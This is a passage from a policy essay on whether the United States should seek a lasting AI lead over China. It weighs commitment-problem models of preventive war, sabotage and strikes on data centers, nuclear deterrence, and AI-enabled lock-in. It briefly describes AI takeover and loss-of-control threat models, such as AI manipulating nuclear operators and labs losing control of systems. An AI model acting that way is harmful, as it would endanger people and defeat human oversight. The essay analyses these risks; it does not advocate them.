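That assurance was weak in a way that fits Pauly's argument. In the same month, the US Treasury acted against a Macau bank that held North Korean money, and about $25 million ended up frozen. Pyongyang could see that the diplomats did not control everyone in Washington who could hurt it. Still, North Korea's behavior before 2011 suggests that it would probably have kept its weapons even if NATO had not intervened in Libya. The main dispute in Hanoi was also over how much Kim would give up for how much sanctions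 relief. The intervention may have made him more stubborn, and it certainly gave his diplomats a good argument.

Iran is better evidence that a broken promise does not rule out later deals. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, complained about America's record of breaking commitments, yet Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, less than four years after Gaddafi's death. The negotiators had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and terrorism, and a new law restricted how Congress could interfere. Iran also kept some of its centrifuges, so it was risking less than Gaddafi had. But Trump later withdrew from the deal, and Khamenei was killed in strikes, so the next government that Washington asks to disarm will have both Libya and Iran to consider.

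The Soviet Union made arms agreements with American presidents who openly wanted communism to end. Reagan predicted in 1982 that Marxism-Leninism would end up on the "ash heap of history", and five years later he and Gorbachev signed the INF treaty. Moscow could tolerate Reagan's hopes because it still had thousands of other warheads, whereas Gaddafi's deal left him depending on the good faith of people who had once tried to bomb him. So a leading state can want its rival's regime to fall and still negotiate limits, provided the limits leave the rival able to protect itself.

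### What an AI assurance would have to contain

China would give up less under an AI agreement than Libya did under the 2003 deal, because China would keep its nuclear weapons. But if American AI became able to find Chinese submarines and missile launchers, or to disable the systems that command them, those weapons would protect the Party less each year. An American assurance would therefore have to cover China's nuclear deterrent. Washington could promise not to use AI to prepare a disarming first strike, but Beijing would have trouble checking that it kept the promise, since software that tracks ships can also track submarines.

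Washington would also have to specify what its promise rules out. In the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly distinguishes a general message that one means no harm from a promise to spare a rival that complies. Aschenbrenner's "noninterference" sounds like the second, but it leaves open whether Washington could fund exiles, sabotage police computers or send uncensored chatbots through the firewall. Beijing sees all of these as subversion, while many Americans would see the chatbots as free speech. A narrower promise would be easier to keep. In 1962 President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. The United States continued its embargo and, for a time, its plots against Fidel Castro, but it has not invaded.

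China would need to know which restrictions would end if it complied. If Washington lifted chip controls in return for limits on AI and then restored the controls over Taiwan or Xinjiang, Beijing would have accepted those limits for nothing. A deal would also have to bind Congress, preferably through a treaty, although a later president might still withdraw from it. It would have to bind the AI companies too, because they might soon be able to run a large propaganda campaign or cyberattack by themselves.

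Inspections create another danger for the weaker side. A full list of China's data centers would help inspectors, but it would also show an attacker what to target. In 2003 the negotiators could ease Gaddafi's fear of confessing because they already knew most of what he was hiding. Satellites can give negotiators some of the same advance knowledge about large data centers. American data centers would also have to be open to Chinese inspectors, so that neither side is exposed alone.

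A growing lead would make promises of safety and of access to AI harder to believe. Pauly writes that the ideal threat "loses its teeth" once the other side complies. For AI, this would mean letting China buy or build enough compute that Washington could not easily repeat the threat. Supporters of a lasting lead therefore have to offer Beijing a weaker promise or accept a smaller lead. Given how Party leaders already read American intentions, a weaker promise probably won't be enough.

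Washington could learn how much the Libyan precedent matters by offering to lift specific sanctions if North Korea limits its arsenal, without requiring it to disarm fully. If Kim accepted, fear of Gaddafi's fate would look like a real obstacle to full disarmament, while a refusal would suggest that he mostly uses Libya as an excuse. If China accepted limits on its AI, with inspections, while American leaders still openly hoped for the end of Party rule, that would be the best evidence that regime-change aims need not prevent an AI deal.

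## What happens if the rival neither reforms nor falls

A lasting AI lead could leave the Chinese Communist Party in power and China permanently shut out of advanced AI, with no terms of entry that its rulers could accept. Strong single-party states have usually survived outside pressure, so this is one of the likelier results. The argument for seeking a lead in order to free China therefore depends on this outcome being bearable, and the case for coexistence is stronger the worse the outcome would be.

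### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that suits both better than fighting. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they can fail even when neither misjudges the other's strength. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot bind itself to settle later for what it would accept today, which political scientists call a commitment problem. The weakening state may attack first, even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

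Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war now but only a 10 percent chance from next year on. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the value, and the winner would keep the rest. The declining state can expect half of 80, or 40 a year, if it fights now. If it waits, its rival could expect 72 a year from a war and will demand at least that much, leaving the declining state at most 28.

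An equal split would give each side 50, which is better than war for both, but the rising state would want to break that agreement next year. The rising state could instead offer a much larger share now, but even that would not be enough. If both states value each year 5 percent less than the one before, fighting now is worth 800 in total to the declining state. Receiving all 100 this year and 28 a year afterward is worth only 632, so the declining state fights.

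Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several kinds of war fit this pattern. In his model, a patient state prefers to fight when

Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the coming drop in its chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. The speed of the shift also matters. If the same drop took ten years, the rising state could make large concessions in each of them, and peace could be worth up to about 1,140 to the declining state. A lead that grows slowly is therefore less dangerous than a sudden jump to superintelligence.

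Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. He doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made them much more willing to risk war. The remedy he describes is for the rising state to give away or limit some of its new strength. For AI, that could mean letting China have more compute as American models improve, which supporters of a lasting lead want to prevent.

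### Sabotage, Taiwan and strikes on data centers

Because Δ can't be more than 1, Powell's condition can't hold if a war would destroy more than half of what is at stake. A full nuclear war would destroy more than that. The greater danger comes from actions that a government expects to keep limited, such as hacking a training run or blockading Taiwan.

But this calculation assumes that peace leaves the declining state's rulers with something. If they expect to be overthrown whatever they do, peace is worth nothing to them, and even a war that destroyed 90 percent of the value would look better as long as they had some chance of surviving it. An American aim of regime change therefore weakens the main reason to expect restraint from Beijing.

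In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning an AI lead into permanent dominance. A rival that controlled superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival, and so could one that lost control of it. They expected states to threaten sabotage, from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centers. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defended the idea, arguing that the right precautions could turn the urge to sabotage into stable deterrence. If they are right, America could keep a lead only as long as China did not see it as a path to monopoly.

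Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that this would be stable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that each country would have to see how close the other was to superintelligence, which is harder than counting missiles. A government that noticed too late would fail to deter anyone, and one that misread an ordinary training run could start a needless conflict. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain.

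Taiwan is the most likely place for a limited attack to escalate. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and export controls already deny China the best of them, so China would lose less AI hardware than America if the factories stopped. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

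Supporters of a lead can reply that a preventive war remains improbable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives them some good reasons, although it opposes racing. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over computer work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and visible signs that AI was rapidly improving itself might frighten Beijing as much as those missiles frightened Washington.

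The leader might also be the one to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) judges the chance of war to be low, but finds that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a Washington think tank report from August 2026, raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centers to stop China from reaching AGI first. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that many people called the idea reckless. Strikes on data centers have a precedent, since Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. A policy of keeping China behind forever would raise the question of whether to strike each time China came close to catching up.

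### Would nuclear deterrence still work?

Fearon doubts that AI will create the kind of power shift he wrote about in 1995. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state with secure nuclear forces can protect itself however far its economy and technology fall behind. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it.

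To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all the other side's weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defense. Fearon points out that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse against the real target. If it took 1,000 steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the attack would succeed only 37 percent of the time. A desperate state could try to get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into the leader's cities.

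In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that fear alone could start a war. Nuclear rivals had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, while AI could transform the military balance within months. Amodei isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would hold. He worries that AI could find submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces, or blind the satellites that detect launches. It might also help take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without a clear moment for a nuclear response.

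Fearon's argument reassures people who fear a Chinese attack, but it also undermines hopes for what an AI lead could achieve. If nuclear weapons protect the Party from superior AI, the lead can't force it out, but if they don't, the lead is more powerful and the Party has a much better reason to act early.

### Medicine for people who did not choose their rulers

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. About 11 million people die in China each year. If the new treatments could postpone one in ten of those deaths, about 1.1 million people would die years earlier than necessary for each year China was excluded. Nearly all of them would have had no say in their government's refusal to reform. Amodei makes the same point about Party repression, writing that the Chinese people are its most likely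 victims and have no voice in what their government does.

As supporters of a lead can point out, the chip controls don't stop anyone from selling medicine to China, and the entente strategy would offer China more. But exemptions for medicine can fail in practice. Although American sanctions on Iran exempted medicine, many banks refused to handle the payments, and some Iranian patients could not get their drugs. An exemption for AI-designed medicine would need banks, insurers and regulators that were willing to use it.

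The coalition could share a good deal at little military risk. Finished products are the easiest to share, and equipment that can do any kind of work is the hardest.

| Benefit | Military risk | How the coalition could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | Very low | Sell them, or license Chinese factories to make them |
| Scientific results | Usually low, but some biology could help people make weapons | Publish them after screening |
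| AI services for doctors and teachers | Moderate, since users could try to copy the model | Run them in data centers abroad, with limits on use |
| Model weights | High, and nobody can take them back | Share only old or specialized models |
| Advanced chips | High, since a chip that serves a hospital can also serve an army | Put them in data centers under joint inspection |

The Cold War offers a precedent for cooperating with a rival while restricting its access to technology. While CoCom, the Western export-control committee, was limiting Soviet access to computers, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against disease. In 1959 Soviet scientists tested the American virologist Albert Sabin's oral polio vaccine on more than ten million people, and the results helped win its approval in the United States. Both countries later supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

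Sharing would still help the Party a little, because healthier citizens and a richer economy would make it more popular. Someone who hopes to exhaust the regime may see that as a reason to withhold even medicine. The military case for that is very weak, so they would have to defend it as deliberate pressure on the public.

### A closed and armed bloc

China could also survive exclusion by turning inward. Cuba has lasted more than sixty years under an embargo, and China has far more people, industry and scientists. Mao's government did something similar from 1964. Fearing attack by the United States and later the Soviet Union, it built factories in remote mountain valleys in a program called the Third Front. The program took up a huge share of state investment for more than a decade. Many of the factories were badly sited and inefficient, but the Party accepted the waste for the sake of security.

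A modern version would probably put military AI and domestic chips ahead of household income. Fewer foreigners would work in China, and fewer Chinese would study abroad. The two sides would know less about each other's AI accidents, and Chinese labs under pressure to catch up might take more risks with systems they could not reliably control. Beijing could also supply surveillance systems and weapons to other governments Washington had shut out.

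Powell describes the further danger that a state in such a standoff may tire of paying for deterrence. If guarding against China cost an extra 2 percent of national income every year, and each year counted 5 percent less than the one before, the total would be worth 40 percent of one year's income. A government that thought it could remove the threat for less would be tempted to try. The losses in a nuclear war would be vastly greater, so the temptation would be serious only if leaders believed, perhaps wrongly, that their AI could disarm China with small losses.

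People who favor a lead reply that the West lived with a closed, armed Soviet bloc for four decades, and that trade with an open China helped pay for the Chinese military. These are strong points against assuming that openness makes a rival safe. But the Soviet standoff came close to nuclear war at least once, and a standoff with no planned end would leave much more time for a war to start by accident.

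### If China broke up

The Soviet Union left behind roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. Most were in Russia, but Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also had strategic weapons, and the arsenal on Ukraine's territory was the third-largest in the world. During the August 1991 coup, the plotters cut Gorbachev off from the communications he needed to control a launch.

The aftermath went much better than many people feared. In late November 1991 Congress passed a bill by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the government spend up to $400 million of the defense budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Soldiers had moved the smaller battlefield weapons to Russia by mid-1992. The last strategic warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least twenty bombs, out of a poorly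 guarded factory in Kazakhstan. That year police in Germany and the Czech Republic caught smugglers with smaller amounts of nuclear material.

Supporters of pressure can cite this as evidence that a nuclear state can break up without disaster. China also has far fewer warheads, about 600 at the start of 2025 by the usual estimate, and has traditionally stored most of them separately from their missiles. That would make them easier to secure if one loyal force held the storage sites.

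But the Soviet case depended on luck and cooperation. The army's chain of command survived, Russia wanted the weapons back, and its new government was friendly enough to let Americans help. A Chinese collapse that followed years of American pressure might leave commanders who regarded the United States as the enemy. Ukraine's experience would also make a successor state less willing to disarm. Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads in return for promises to respect its borders, but Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

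China's AI would be even harder to secure than its warheads, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them. If the government lost control of its labs, dangerous military or biological models could spread before anyone knew which copies were missing.

### Power without an outside check

Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors he fears might abuse it. His list also includes AI companies, including his own. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. Because AI could remove the need for human enforcers, a handful of people might be able to run a drone army.

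He wants a ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, tight controls on autonomous weapons, and close scrutiny of AI companies. These rules would be sensible whether or not America leads, but a lasting lead would make them harder to keep. Officials could describe each limit as a gift to China, and the emergency that justified secrecy would never end. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who used game theory to conclude that a race to superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy and raise the risk of war.

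Foreign rivals have sometimes helped restrain American conduct at home. In 1952 the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation damaged the country's standing abroad and gave communists material for propaganda. The court ruled against segregated schools two years later, though the ruling was mainly the achievement of Black Americans who had fought segregation for decades. A United States with no serious competitor would have less reason to care how it looked. But fear of the Soviet Union also led to blacklists and illegal spying on Americans, so competition is an unreliable check.

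Supporters of a lead reply that democracies have courts, elections and a free press, which the Party lacks. They also want a coalition to hold the lead, so that its members can restrain one another. This would work much better if several members had their own frontier models and large data centers. With most new AI compute going to the United States, its allies would have little power to object.

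### Arrangements that AI could make permanent

Past empires ended partly because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and officials stopped obeying. In a 2022 paper on AGI and lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could remove these causes of change. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally, compare the copies and repair any that had changed. It could also test new AI systems for loyalty before giving them power.

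Suppose an institution kept nine copies of its goals, and each had a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If the institution restored damaged copies from the majority, it would lose the goals only if five or more copies failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 80 million years. This assumes that the copies fail independently. An enemy who could attack them all at once would make the loss much more likely.

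Finnveden and his colleagues concluded that it would be technically possible for such institutions to last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would also need protection from outside enemies, which it could have if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. A coalition with a permanent monopoly on advanced AI would come close to meeting that condition.

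If someone is going to lock in the world's political arrangements, it is much better for democracies to do it than for the Chinese Communist Party. But democracies could also lock in their own mistakes, such as continuing to exclude a billion people's descendants, who had never threatened anyone. Amodei's "eternal 1991" is attractive only if people can still decide to end it.

The same technology might help with the commitment problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that AGI could let countries make binding promises. If both governments could inspect an AI system and trust it to enforce an agreement, a rising America could commit to sharing compute later, which would give China less reason to fight now. Nobody has built such a system, and the weaker side would need strong evidence that the stronger one had not tampered with it.

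### Compared with an autocracy in the lead

If China took the lead, democracies could face most of these dangers themselves. They would be the declining side and would have to trust the promises of the Chinese Communist Party, which tolerates no opposition. Amodei fears that the leader could use each generation of AI to build a better one and might become impossible to catch. He thinks the Party has the clearest path to a totalitarian state run by AI. Even someone who dislikes American dominance could reasonably prefer it to a Chinese lead.

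How likely this is depends largely on nuclear deterrence. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, because America has nuclear weapons. The more someone doubts this, the more reason they have to want America to stay ahead, and to fear that China would start a preventive war.

There are also alternatives to American or Chinese dominance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the United States better able to withstand hostile AI, whoever is ahead. Stronger cyber defenses and safer nuclear command systems would reduce the harm a Chinese lead could do, and they would not make Beijing feel trapped.

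Fear of an autocracy in the lead is therefore a good reason for democracies to stay ahead, but a much weaker reason to shut China out without offering acceptable terms. A coalition could keep its best chips and models while sharing medicine and most science, and it could offer Beijing more compute in return for inspections and limits. The coalition would lose some of its advantage, but sharing on these terms would prevent much of the human harm of exclusion and give Chinese leaders something to lose by fighting. If the lead were growing very fast, though, even generous terms might not reassure them.

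Beijing's behavior as the AI gap changes would be the best evidence on the danger of war. If the American lead grew to a year or more and Beijing responded mainly with spending and diplomacy, preventive action would look unlikely. Attacks on American labs or pressure on Taiwan after major AI advances would suggest that the commitment problem is real.
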